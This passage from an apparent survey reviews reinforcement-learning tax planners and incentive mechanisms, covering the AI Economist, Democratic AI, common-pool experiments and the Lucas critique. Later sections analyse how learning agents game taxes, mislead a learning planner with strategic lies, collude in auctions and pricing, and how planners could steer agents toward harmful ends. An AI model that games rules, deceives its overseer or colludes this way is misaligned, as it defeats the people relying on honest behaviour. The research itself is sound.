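A planner's measured advantage depends on how well researchers have tuned the baselines it is compared with. In the 2020 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues reported that their planner improved equality times productivity by 16% over the Saez tax, using an estimated elasticity in the Saez formula. In the 2022 version, they searched for the elasticity that worked best, and the gain was 12%. They also changed the labor costs between versions, so the stronger baseline may explain only part of the drop.

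Tests should also include simple policies. Rawat describes a comparison by Wang and colleagues (2025) of nine learning algorithms that set interest rates in a model fitted to US data. Basic Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table and uses no neural network, had the best average result. It also beat a Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and economic output. Rawat calls the finding preliminary because the model is simple and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

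The obvious simple baseline for a tax planner is its own average schedule, held fixed. Evidence is mixed on how much worse this schedule would perform. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the AI Economist's planner did just as well in Gather-Trade-Build when it observed only constants, which suggests it has little need to adjust its rates. However, in 2020 Zheng and colleagues described a fixed learned schedule as competitive with the Saez tax in simulation, and described their full planner as substantially better. The full planner changes its rates from year to year. The fixed schedule came from a different set of training runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the rates.

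The 2022 paper suggests that simpler taxes achieve lower welfare, but leaves measuring the difference to future work. The size of the difference matters because a tax that nobody can explain would be hard to introduce even if it performed well.

### New agents under a frozen policy

Zheng and colleagues calculate their main results from the last 3,000 episodes of training, so they score the planner on the agents it trained with. Those agents had faced random taxes early on and a changing tax policy afterward. Agents that start from scratch under the final policy could behave differently. They might find better ways to lower their tax because the rules have stopped changing, or they might never learn to work because high rates can make an untrained agent's first houses not worth building.

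Retraining agents both with and without an initial tax-free period would therefore help. If welfare falls only for agents taxed from the start, the policy may work for experienced agents but be hard for beginners to learn under. If it falls in both cases, the original score depended on the agents that trained with the planner. The paper's main text doesn't describe any such retraining for the learned policy.

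Changing the agents' preferences is a harder test. In Gather-Trade-Build, every agent values coins with the same formula and a curvature of ρ = 0.23. Take a skilled agent that has 300 coins and the materials for a house, and that keeps 27 of the 30 coins the house earns. Those 27 coins add about 7.2 to its utility, while the labor of building subtracts 2.1. If ρ were 0.5, the coins would add only about 1.5, so the agent would stop building. A tax that relies on this agent's income would then collect much less.

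How much agents care about the future may matter just as much. Zheng and colleagues chose their discount factor for practical reasons and didn't tune it. Rawat finds that none of the macroeconomic studies he surveys tests its results across a realistic range of discount factors.

Replications by other teams using their own code are also informative. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the AI Economist's planner, but their version never surpassed the federal schedule. Its training was much shorter, so this doesn't refute the original result.

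The most thorough transfer test in Rawat's survey concerns interest rates. Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024) trained a central-bank policy on a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1987 to 2007. Within that model, the best learned policy reduced the bank's loss by 43% compared with common rules and the actual interest rate. They then tested their learned rules in eleven other economic models, and inflation and output still varied less than under the standard rules. Researchers could test a tax policy the same way, for instance by training it in Gather-Trade-Build and testing it in TaxAI, the model based on US household data.

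### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. For example, if a government used the incomes people earn at a tax rate of 30% to calculate what a rate of 50% would raise, it would probably overestimate the revenue, because incomes would probably fall at the higher rate.

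Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt along with the policy. This is true of responses the simulation allows. When the planner raises a rate, agents can build less, trade less or move income to another year, and the planner learns from the result. A fixed formula for how people behave would miss these responses.

The claim is too broad for real economies, though, because the agents can respond only through the actions they have. They can't hide income, move abroad, learn a better-paid skill or start a company. Rawat similarly objects that the ranking of the taxes depends on there being no responses outside the modeled actions. If a real tax drove skilled workers abroad, a simulation without emigration would miss this, however long the agents trained.

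The critique also applies to how Zheng and colleagues set up the simulation. They adjusted the distribution of skills, the labor costs and the curvature of utility so that incomes under the federal tax roughly matched US incomes in 2018. Many combinations of these settings could match those incomes but lead agents to respond differently to a new tax.

Suppose two model economies both have a flat tax of 30%, and a worker in each earns 100. The elasticity is 0.4 in the first economy and 1 in the second. The data from 2018 would look the same in both. If the rate rises to 50%, the first worker's income falls to 87 and the second's to 71. The rate that raises the most revenue is 71% in the first economy and 50% in the second. A planner would learn the right tax for the elasticity its designer chose.

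If people study longer when they expect to keep more of their pay, the distribution of skills also depends on taxes. A designer who fits that distribution to 2018 incomes and then holds it fixed while changing the tax makes the mistake Lucas described. Letting agents choose how long to study would address this case, but the designer would still need data on how people make that choice.

The way the agents learn is another assumption. They train for hundreds of millions of steps with a standard algorithm and can see the current tax rates. Real taxpayers experience far fewer tax changes and often act on news of a reform before it takes effect.

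Zheng and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they write that their conclusions aren't meant for the real world. They note that the simulation isn't grounded in real-world data and has only a few agents, all with simple preferences. They recommend calibrating future simulations with behavioral data and designing policies that still work when reality differs from the simulation. They also warn that someone could manipulate a more advanced version to increase inequality and use the AI's results as cover, and that a simulation that represents some groups poorly could produce biased policies.

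### Larger populations

On both objectives, the AI Economist's lead over the Saez tax was smaller with ten agents than with four. This doesn't establish a trend, because the comparison covers only two population sizes and the larger population also had a larger map. But there are reasons to think results from four agents may not carry over to larger populations.

With four agents, only the most skilled one reaches the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. The same tax schedule applies to every agent, but in practice the planner can tailor that bracket's rate to a single agent. In a country, millions of people with different jobs and skills would share the bracket. Adding agents while keeping the schedule fixed also makes the tax heavier, because each agent gets back a smaller share of its own tax through the rebate.

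A simulation with many agents can also be checked against theory. Rawat describes a model by Gabriele and colleagues (2026) in which learning households choose how much to work and consume. The model reproduces the standard textbook solution with one household, and the wealth distribution of the Krusell-Smith model, a well-known model of an economy with many unequal households, with 529. The model has no planner, so this checks only the agents, but a planner trained in such an economy would at least face agents whose behavior matches a known result.

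### The AI Economist with human players

Zheng and colleagues tested a learned tax on people in 2020. They recruited US participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four on the Open-Quadrant map. Participants played five-minute episodes under no tax, the federal schedule, the Saez tax and a learned schedule, in random order. They received $5 for a session of four episodes, plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility.

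The learned schedule, called Camelback, taxes income between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than the other schedules do. It stayed fixed throughout the experiment. Zheng and colleagues didn't retrain it for people, but they did change the game:

- They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was easy enough to use.
- Only building cost labor, and it cost 50% more than in the simulation.
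- People produced less than the trained agents, so all the income brackets were a third of their original size.
- The screen showed how many more houses a participant could profitably build in the current tax period.

The experiment had two batches, one with 58 participants in 57 episodes and one with 57 participants in 68 episodes. In the first, Camelback scored similarly to the Saez tax on equality times productivity. It scored higher than the federal schedule and no tax, but only its advantage over no tax was statistically significant. In the second batch, Camelback scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on utility weighted by inverse income.

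So the experiment doesn't show that the learned tax beats Saez on the objective for which the paper claims a 16% gain in simulation. This isn't surprising, since Zheng and colleagues attribute the Saez formula's weakness in Gather-Trade-Build mainly to trading, which the human version didn't include.

The statistics also call for some caution. In the first batch, Zheng and colleagues compared the taxes participant by participant, which makes the sample look larger than it is because the four people in an episode share the same equality and productivity. They tested the second batch by group, which avoids the problem. Across both batches, they excluded the 14 episodes in which total production was below 1,000 coins, to remove those with connection problems or inactive players. But a tax that discourages work also lowers production, so this rule could hide some of the harm a bad tax does.

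The paper also reports a failed transfer. Planners that still chose tax rates quite randomly did worse with people than more settled planners, so the researchers took the Camelback schedule from a planner with little randomness. If they learned this from trials with people, human results helped select the schedule before the main test.

Some people also blocked access to wood and stone or trapped others in corners, which the agents had not done. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains this, since an agent that wants to buy or sell materials gains little by obstructing others. The main text of the 2022 version doesn't include the human experiment.

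### Training on models of people

The AI Economist trains its planner with agents that learn to maximize their utility, but a planner can instead train on virtual players that imitate people. Researchers record many games between human participants and train a neural network to predict each player's next choice from the game so far. Copies of this network stand in for people while the planner learns, because training on live participants would take too long and cost too much.

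In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used this approach to train a planner that people would vote for. Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put into a common fund. One player, the head, always receives 10 coins, and each of the other three receives 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner decides how to divide it.

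The researchers compared the planner with three fixed rules. To see how they differ, suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and each of the others contributes 3 of 4. The fund then holds 14 coins, which grow to 22.4.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Head receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.00 | 4.80 |
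| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 4.07 | 6.11 |

Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin it contributes, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes this problem but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head in this example gets back less than it put in, and in a first experiment head players' contributions did not rise.

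The planner learned by policy gradient to win as many votes as possible from the virtual players. The researchers tested it with new participants, used data from those games to improve the virtual players, and retrained the planner. Repeating these steps partly answers Lucas's objection, because the virtual players then reflect how people responded to the new policy.

To find the strongest rival, they also ran a tournament among a family of rules that includes the three above. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so the planner competed against the best rule in that family.

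In the final tests, participants played ten rounds under each of two mechanisms and then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The chance of getting a mechanism equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less.

| Rival mechanism | Votes cast | Share for the learned mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
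| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

The human referees were former players who had practiced for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned mechanism won 64.5% of the vote when all players received the same number of coins. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4%, which was not significantly different from half.

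The learned mechanism broadly follows the liberal egalitarian rule, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. Its payouts depend only on the current round's contributions, so Koster and colleagues could plot its whole policy as a surface.

The comparison most relevant to the AI Economist is with the other learned planner, which Koster and colleagues trained in the same way but on players that learned to maximize their own return, much as the AI Economist's agents do. In unequal groups, this planner gave most of the money to the three poorer players. With real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer players. When all players received the same number of coins, the two planners did equally well. A policy trained on rational agents can therefore work with people in one version of a game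 and fail in another.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that winning votes is a limited goal. A planner trained to win votes could favor a majority at the expense of a minority. The researchers present the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to consider, and they reject the idea of letting AI govern.

### A common pool with human players

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner a harder task. It manages a pool of up to 200 units for four players. In each round it decides how much every player gets, and the players choose how much to return. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool. If the pool runs out, the game is over. (The formula in the main text implies faster growth, but the instructions to players and the methods section both give 40%.)

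If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 to refill the pool, which leaves them 57 to keep in each round. But when the planner always divides the pool equally, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool and gets back only 0.35 in the next round, so players have good reason to keep everything.

The alternative is to give each player a share in proportion to what it returned last time. But a player who returns nothing then receives nothing, has nothing to return, and is out of the game for good. The baselines in the study mix the two rules. In round t, player i gets

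$$e_{i,t}=w\,\frac{R_t}{4}+(1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}},$$

where R_t is the size of the pool and c_{i,t−1} is what the player returned in the previous round. Equal division is w = 1, and proportional division is w = 0.

The researchers trained virtual players on several hundred human games with randomly chosen values of w. They then trained the planner to maximize the total these players kept. Unlike the 2022 planner, this planner has a memory, so it can respond to a player's earlier behavior.

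In the first experiment, 160 groups played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each of four mechanisms. Under equal division, only 5% of games reached the end with all four players still receiving units, compared with 30% under an even mix of equal and proportional division. Under proportional division alone, 60% of games reached the end, but never with all four players still receiving units. With the learned planner, 65% of games reached the end, more than half of them with all four players.

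Players also kept about 150% more in total under the planner than under proportional division, the best baseline. The Gini index of what they kept was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The planner usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled.

Koster and colleagues turned the second pattern into a simple rule that adjusts w to the size of the pool:

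$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

When the pool holds 100 units, w is practically zero, so a player who returned nothing gets nothing. At 180 units, w is about 0.1, and the same player gets 4.4 units. When the pool is full, everyone gets 50 units. Excluded players therefore receive enough to contribute again only once the pool is large enough.

In a second experiment, this rule and the learned planner produced similar totals, both higher than under proportional division, and the rule's outcomes were more equal. The researchers then trained a new planner on data that included games under both mechanisms. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per mechanism, the new planner produced a somewhat higher total than the rule, but the rule's outcomes were again more equal.

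Players judged the rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and said they would rather play with it again. In the second experiment they had received an explanation of how the rule worked, which may have improved both its results and its popularity. Any such benefit is also an advantage of using a rule short enough to explain.

The study also provides a limited test of the Lucas critique, which warns that a model fitted under one set of policies may fail under new ones. The first virtual players were trained only on games with fixed values of w, yet they accurately predicted how people would behave in this game under the learned planner and the simple rule.

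Behavior changed with experience, though. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row under either the new planner or proportional division. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under proportional division. Virtual players trained on single games can't show such changes. The experiment didn't include the simple rule, so it doesn't show whether that rule also works better with practice. In simulation, the original planner kept games going for 271 rounds on average, far longer than any of the human games.

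These results come from groups of four who share one pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies networks in which each participant is also a local pool and exchanges resources only with its neighbors. The local pools overlap, and some participants have more connections than others. A rule based on the size of a single shared pool, like the one above, would have to change to work in such a network.

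## How taxed agents can exploit a learning planner

An agent can lower its tax within the rules by timing its income to suit the schedule. If the planner is still learning, the agent can also try to behave in ways that lead the planner to set better rates for that agent.

### Tax gaming

In the AI Economist, where a planner can set new tax rates every year, high earners learned to shift income from one year to another. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, as opposed to tax evasion, which was impossible because the agents couldn't hide income from the planner.

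Agents gain from this kind of gaming when marginal rates fall as income rises. For example, an agent might earn 200 coins over two years under a schedule that taxes the first 100 coins of each year's income at one rate and the rest at another.

| Income in each year | Tax at 40%, then 10% | Tax at 10%, then 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 0 and 200 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 |

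If tax rates fall as income rises, an agent that earns all its income in one year pays the 40% rate on 100 coins instead of 200. Doing this when rates rise with income pushes half of the agent's income into the higher bracket and raises its tax by 30 coins.

In the schedule that the planner learned for four agents, the marginal tax rate falls steeply at 160 coins. Under the illustrative rates used earlier (nothing below 39 coins, 60% between 39 and 160, and 10% between 160 and 510), an agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 145.2 coins in tax. If it earns the same total as 39 coins one year and 281 the next, it pays 84.7. This saves it 60.5 coins in tax, but every agent's rebate, including its own, shrinks by a quarter of that amount.

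Gather-Trade-Build makes such shifts easy because Zheng and colleagues define a year's income as the change in an agent's coins over that year. An agent can buy wood and stone late in one year, which lowers that year's income, and build houses with them in the next.

Zheng and colleagues measured gaming by comparing the tax an agent paid with what it would have paid if it had earned its average income every year. They found none under the progressive US federal schedule, but no other result was possible, because uneven income cannot lower the total tax when rates only rise with income. When rates fall as income rises, even accidental swings in income count as gaming. Comparing how uneven incomes are with and without the tax would show how much of the unevenness is deliberate.

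Across all the tax policies, gaming tended to increase with tax revenue. The learned policy lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected the most overall. If the richest of four agents saves 60.5 coins in tax and production stays the same, the planner's score, equality times productivity, falls by 60.5. The planner trained with agents that gamed its taxes, so its score already included such losses. It still kept the low rates on high incomes, presumably because they encouraged the best builder to keep working.

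### Taxing average income

The economist William Vickrey proposed a remedy in 1939: tax people on their average income over several years. If an agent has earned Z_k coins in total after k years, and T is the yearly tax schedule, its tax in year k is

$$k\,T\!\left(\frac{Z_k}{k}\right)-\text{tax already paid}.$$

After n years an agent has paid n T(Z_n/n), which depends only on its total income Z_n, so shifting income between years no longer changes its total tax. In the example with falling rates, an agent that earns 0 and then 200 pays nothing in the first year and 2 × 40 = 80 in the second, the same total as an agent that earns 100 twice. With rising rates, both pay 20.

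However, averaging can leave an agent owing tax in a year when it earns nothing. If rates fall as income rises, an agent that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 in the first year and owes another 30 in the second. In Gather-Trade-Build, it may have already spent its coins on materials and be unable to pay.

Averaging also works poorly when the planner changes its rates every year. If the newest schedule applies to the whole average, the planner changes the tax on income from earlier years. If each year keeps its own schedule, agents can again gain by moving income into years with lower rates.

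The planner could instead use only rates that rise with income, but it would have to give up the low rates on high incomes. Agents whose income is naturally irregular would also pay more than others with the same total income, as in the right-hand column of the table.

### Misleading a planner that learns

Agents that game a tax take its rates as given, but an agent could also try to lower the rates by cutting its work sharply whenever they go up. In the earlier example with the Saez formula, raising the estimated elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowered the best rate from 31.5% to 11.8%. A high earner that exaggerates its response could raise the planner's estimate and so lower its own tax, though it would give up some income now.

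The agents in the AI Economist have little opportunity to learn this, because their training maximizes reward within one episode, while the planner's network changes between episodes. They could learn to influence next year's rates within an episode, but not to steer the planner's training. A planner's good results with such agents are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an agent that plans further ahead.

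*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) gives a small example of what a far-sighted agent can do. The planner chooses one of two rules, and the agent then chooses a response.

| Planner's rule | Agent's response | Planner's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | B | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | A | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

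An honest agent, one that always picks the response with the higher immediate reward, answers both rules with A. The planner learns that rule 1 earns it 0.3 and rule 2 earns it 0.2, so it settles on rule 1 and the agent gets 0.1. If the agent instead answers rule 1 with B, its reward falls by 0.05 each time, but rule 1 now earns the planner only 0.1. The planner then settles on rule 2, and the agent gets 1.

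This also works against a no-regret planner, because regret is calculated using only the agent's actual responses. With the agent answering B, always choosing rule 1 would have earned the planner 0.1 per round. The planner therefore has no regret about choosing rule 2, which earns it 0.2, although it would earn 0.3 with an honest agent.

Yu and Chen also give a general method for finding the best manipulation. The agent picks the combination of rule and response that benefits it most, and plans to answer every other rule with whatever hurts the planner most. If the planner would still prefer one of the other rules, the agent moves to its next best combination.

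To manipulate the planner this way, an agent needs to know the planner's rewards. Yu and Chen argue that an agent without this knowledge does best by responding honestly. But if the planner's welfare function is public, agents already know much about its rewards and can learn the rest by observing them. In a randomly generated game with five actions on each side and average rewards between 0 and 1, manipulation raised the agent's average reward by about 0.22 when the agent knew all the rewards. When it had to learn them from noisy observations, its gain over an agent that learned to respond honestly was about 0.3.

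The learning agent doesn't need to be far-sighted if its owner is. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies owners who give their own no-regret agents false information. In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 0.5 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. If both owners tell their agents the truth, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36.

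If one owner instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, that agent produces 1/4. The rival's agent responds by cutting its output to 1/8, and the dishonest owner's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to misreport. When both owners choose their best false reports, each firm produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

This example has no planner. If it had one, an owner could tell its agent that work is more tiring than it is. The agent would then work less at high tax rates, so the planner would learn that high rates raise less revenue than they should.

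### Why a small lie pays

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, work out how much this kind of manipulation can hurt a planner's performance. Their agent has a private type, a number that describes its preferences. The planner estimates the type from noisy observations of the agent's actions and sets the incentive accordingly. The agent knows how the planner learns and can depart from its best immediate action to influence later estimates.

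Let m be the size of that departure in one round, z the planner's estimate, and z* the estimate that would be best for the agent. Apart from a constant, the agent's cost in that round is

$$D\,m^2+q\,(z-z^*)^2,$$

where D and q are positive constants. The value of z* differs from the true type unless the type is zero, so the agent nearly always has a reason to mislead.

In one of the paper's examples, D = 13/9, q = 1/13, and z* is three times the true type, so an agent of type 1 is best off if the planner estimates its type as 3. Suppose the agent copies another type's behavior in every round and the planner eventually estimates that type accurately. The agent's costs and savings per round are then:

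| Type it imitates | Saving from a better estimate | Cost of acting differently | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| 1.4 | 0.111 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.308 | −0.077 |

For small lies, the saving is roughly proportional to the size of the lie, while the loss is proportional to its square, so a small enough lie always leaves the agent better off. The planner can't detect the lie because the agent's actions look exactly like those of the type it imitates.

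The core of the paper's imitation argument is that if a planner could reliably tell two neighboring types apart, an agent of one type would gain by copying the other, and the planner's estimate for that agent would be wrong. No learning rule can avoid this for every type.

Güçlü and colleagues then limit the agent's manipulation with a budget C, which caps the expected sum of D m² over T rounds. They measure the planner's regret against a planner that knows the agent's type. In the worst case, and up to a constant factor, the best achievable regret grows like

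$$\max\big(\log T,\ \min(C,T)\big).$$

The log T term comes from noise. Even with an honest agent, the squared error of the estimate after t rounds is about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T. The C term follows from the quadratic costs. An agent that spends C/T per round can shift the estimate by an amount whose square is proportional to C/T. The planner's loss per round is proportional to that square, so the total loss over T rounds from this shift is proportional to C. Regret can't grow faster than T because the loss in each round is limited.

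Over 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 9 for an honest agent, 100 for an agent with a budget of 100, and 10,000 for one whose budget is at least as large as the number of rounds. In the last case, the planner's average loss per round doesn't shrink, however long it learns.

A simple learning rule achieves this rate without taking the budget as an input. It corrects each past observation for the effect of the incentive at the time, then averages them all. However, Güçlü and colleagues fix the formula that turns the estimate into an incentive and vary only how the planner learns. A planner that could also change this formula might do better.

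They also show that a little manipulation can help the planner. In their example, the planner uses a poor learning rule whose estimate averages only 46% of the agent's true type. The agent wants a higher estimate, so its manipulation partly corrects the error. With a manipulation budget of 0.0003 per round, the planner's average regret falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457, but with a budget of 0.01 it rises to 0.1546. The planner would gain far more by using a better learning rule.

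### The cost of keeping up a false profile

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*. They study a regulator that pays people to make sustainable choices, such as cycling instead of driving, and offers more to people who are harder to persuade. Someone who already likes cycling could pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy. This concern is realistic, and the paper cites evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a benefit meant for the under-employed.

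Much of the earlier work on manipulation assumes that an agent can report a false profile. Araldo and colleagues assume instead that the regulator infers the profile from past choices, so a cyclist who pretends to prefer driving has to drive.

Suppose a trip by bicycle is worth 3 more to a traveler than the same trip by car. If they always cycle and get no subsidy, they gain 3 per trip. To pass as a reluctant cyclist, they have to drive half the time, which cuts their average gain to 1.5 per trip until the regulator reclassifies them. They then get a subsidy of 2 whenever they cycle, which raises the average to 2.5, still less than 3. If they could declare a false profile and keep always cycling, they would gain 5 per trip. A subsidy of 4 would make the pretense worthwhile, but only after enough trips to make up for the early losses.

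The paper also derives an upper limit on the gain from a better subsidy. Before subtracting the cost of the pretense, the gain in round t is at most

$$R\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(t-1)\,I}.$$

R is the difference that the highest subsidy makes to the pretender's expected utility compared with the lowest, and I measures how clearly a single choice can distinguish the two profiles. If the pretense costs at least c per round, it can't pay in any round before

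$$t=1+\frac{2}{I}\left(\frac{c}{R}\right)^2.$$

The limit grows over time, so it gives no protection in the long run. Araldo and colleagues emphasize that the limit is tighter when profiles are harder to tell apart, because the regulator is then slower to reclassify the pretender. But an agent also gives up less by imitating a similar profile. Halving the difference in behavior halves c and reduces I to about a quarter, so the protected period stays about the same length if R doesn't change.

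They tested the idea in a simulation based on travel choices in London, with three profiles that favor cycling, public transport and driving. The subsidies for cycling were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 per trip. Pretending cost the cyclist more than it gained when the regulator had to learn from choices, while it paid off when the regulator accepted a false profile at once. With at most 90 pence at stake, though, there wasn't much to gain. (As printed, the parameters make the driving profile the one most inclined to cycle, so the result is hard to check from the paper alone.)

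The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the agent.

| | Güçlü and colleagues | Araldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible lies | Any size, since types form a continuous range | Only a few fixed profiles |
| Planning | Over all rounds | One false profile for good, with no long-term planning |
| Cost of a small lie | Proportional to its square | Proportional to its size |
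| What the paper calculates | The planner's worst-case loss | One agent's gain from pretending |

The third row matters most. Güçlü and colleagues' honest agent takes its best immediate action, and a small step away from an optimum leaves it almost no worse off. In Araldo and colleagues' model, people choose partly at random, so an honest cyclist sometimes drives even though cycling would be better for them on average. Even a slight increase in driving therefore leaves them noticeably worse off. This random-choice model suits human travelers better than software agents, which can calculate exactly how far to depart from their best action.

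### Paying for attempts that fail

An incentive can also become exploitable even when no agent tries to mislead the learner that sets it. In the Cleanup experiments with Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the harvester at first gave much less reward for cleaning attempts that missed than for successful ones. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses as well.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester may have forgotten the difference between successful cleaning and misses. By then its partner was cleaning successfully, so the harvester saw few misses to learn from. The partner didn't exploit this in the experiment, but an agent that discovered the weakness could collect rewards without cleaning anything, at least until the harvester's incentive function adapted.

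Yang and colleagues point to a minimum rate of exploration for the agents as a remedy. With probability ε, an agent picks an action at random. If it has five actions and ε is 0.1, it takes each one at least 2% of the time, so failed attempts keep appearing in the data. In their Escape Room experiments, where agents kept exploring enough, the incentives stayed correct. However, this exploration also raises the risk of the lapses in cooperation described earlier.

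### Collusion against a planner

One agent among thousands has almost no influence on a shared tax rate, so misleading the planner would take many agents acting together. In a group of four, the top earner may be the only one in its bracket and could then mislead the planner alone.

Agents could also collude to lower their taxes under a fixed schedule. In Gather-Trade-Build, what an agent spends on materials reduces its taxable income. Suppose an agent with a marginal rate of 50% pays 10 coins for a piece of wood it has no use for, and the seller's marginal rate is 20%. The buyer saves 5 coins in tax and the seller owes 2 more, so together they gain 3. The seller could later compensate the buyer by giving it materials for free.

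No experiment appears to have tested whether agents learn to collude against a learning tax planner. The closest case is an auction of pollution permits in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Two agents bid for five batches of permits under a pricing rule meant to make honest bidding the best choice. The agents learned to bid zero on the first batch and let a random tie-break decide the winner. The winner then bid zero on the second batch so the other agent would get it, and they divided the remaining three in a fixed order.

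They did this without communicating, by observing only how many permits each of them held. However, the auctioneer followed a fixed rule and did not learn. The paper also gives the same figure for each agent's return and for their total shared profit. If the agents were learning from shared profit, they had much more reason to collude than competitors would have.

Collusion is better documented in pricing games, where learning agents can keep prices high by punishing any rival that undercuts them. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) reduce collusion by adding a penalty to agents' rewards during training when they act differently after a rival cooperates than after it defects. The penalty grows with the difference, which is 0.7 for an agent that charges the high price 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after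 defection.

The method substantially reduced collusion among simple learners in games where firms choose prices or quantities, and it also worked with neural-network agents in the pricing game. A tax planner could charge a similar penalty, but it would need to know how each agent's behavior depends on past events. The penalty might also do harm in a social dilemma, where agents may rely on the same kind of retaliation to deter each other from defecting.

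### Countermeasures and their costs

A planner can discourage manipulation by responding to new information more slowly. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses such a delay against an agent that plans ahead but values later rewards less. If the benefit of misleading the planner arrives late enough, the agent does almost as well by acting in its short-term interest. The planner's regret then grows at close to the best possible rate, about √T.

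The necessary delay depends on the agent's patience. Suppose a lie lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and raises it by 10 once the planner reacts. If the agent discounts each round by 10%, a delay of 22 rounds makes the lie not worthwhile. At 1% per round, the delay must be 230 rounds. The AI Economist's agents discount each step by only 0.2%, so the delay would have to be 1,151 steps, which is longer than an episode. Güçlü and colleagues' agent doesn't discount at all, so a delay doesn't reduce the value of what it gains later. During the delay, the planner keeps using outdated rates, and agents can still time their income to take advantage of those rates.

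A planner can also stop learning and commit to a fixed schedule. Agents then gain nothing by misleading it, but they can still mislead it earlier, while it is learning which schedule to fix. Suppose the planner in Yu and Chen's example tries each rule for 100 rounds and then keeps the better one for 10,000. By answering rule 1 dishonestly, the agent loses 5 during the trial and gains 9,000 afterward. To prevent this, the planner would need to learn from agents that won't be subject to the final schedule, such as simulated ones, but these may behave differently. A fixed schedule also can't adapt when the economy changes.

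People can still have a reason to manipulate personalized incentives when the formula is fixed and announced. Araldo and colleagues argue that a public authority has to publish its rules in advance, as their regulator does. But its subsidies depend on each person's past choices, so people have a reason to influence what it infers from those choices. Güçlü and colleagues' planner also announces its rules, which lets the agent work out how best to mislead it.

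Continued exploration gives the planner only limited protection against manipulation. In Yu and Chen's tests, one planner chose a rule at random 10% of the time, and the agent still gained about 0.3 by manipulating it. Trying a rule again doesn't help if the agent gives the same misleading response every time. The extra trials can even help an agent that doesn't yet know the planner's rewards, by showing it more of them. Exploration does guard against forgetting, as in Cleanup, but the planner must spend some rounds on rules it expects to be worse.

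Before deployment, a designer can test the planner with agents built to exploit it. Araldo and colleagues propose their model for this purpose, and in small games Yu and Chen's method can find the best manipulation directly. In a larger economy, the designer would train one agent over many rounds of the planner's learning and compare its income with that of an honest agent. This takes far more computation than ordinary training because every attempt includes a full run of the planner's learning. The test also misses any exploit that the test agent can't carry out. For example, an agent that can imitate only a few fixed profiles, like the travelers in the London simulation, would miss the small lies that Güçlü and colleagues show to be profitable.

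## How planners and reward-givers can exploit other agents

A planner that can predict how agents learn can steer them toward any goal. MetaGrad uses its predictions to raise the group's welfare, but the same method would raise one owner's profit if the designer made that the objective. The steering guarantees described earlier also apply to harmful goals. In Stag Hunt, a planner could lead players from mutual cooperation to mutual defection at an average cost that shrinks to zero.

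### A LIO agent with an ordinary partner

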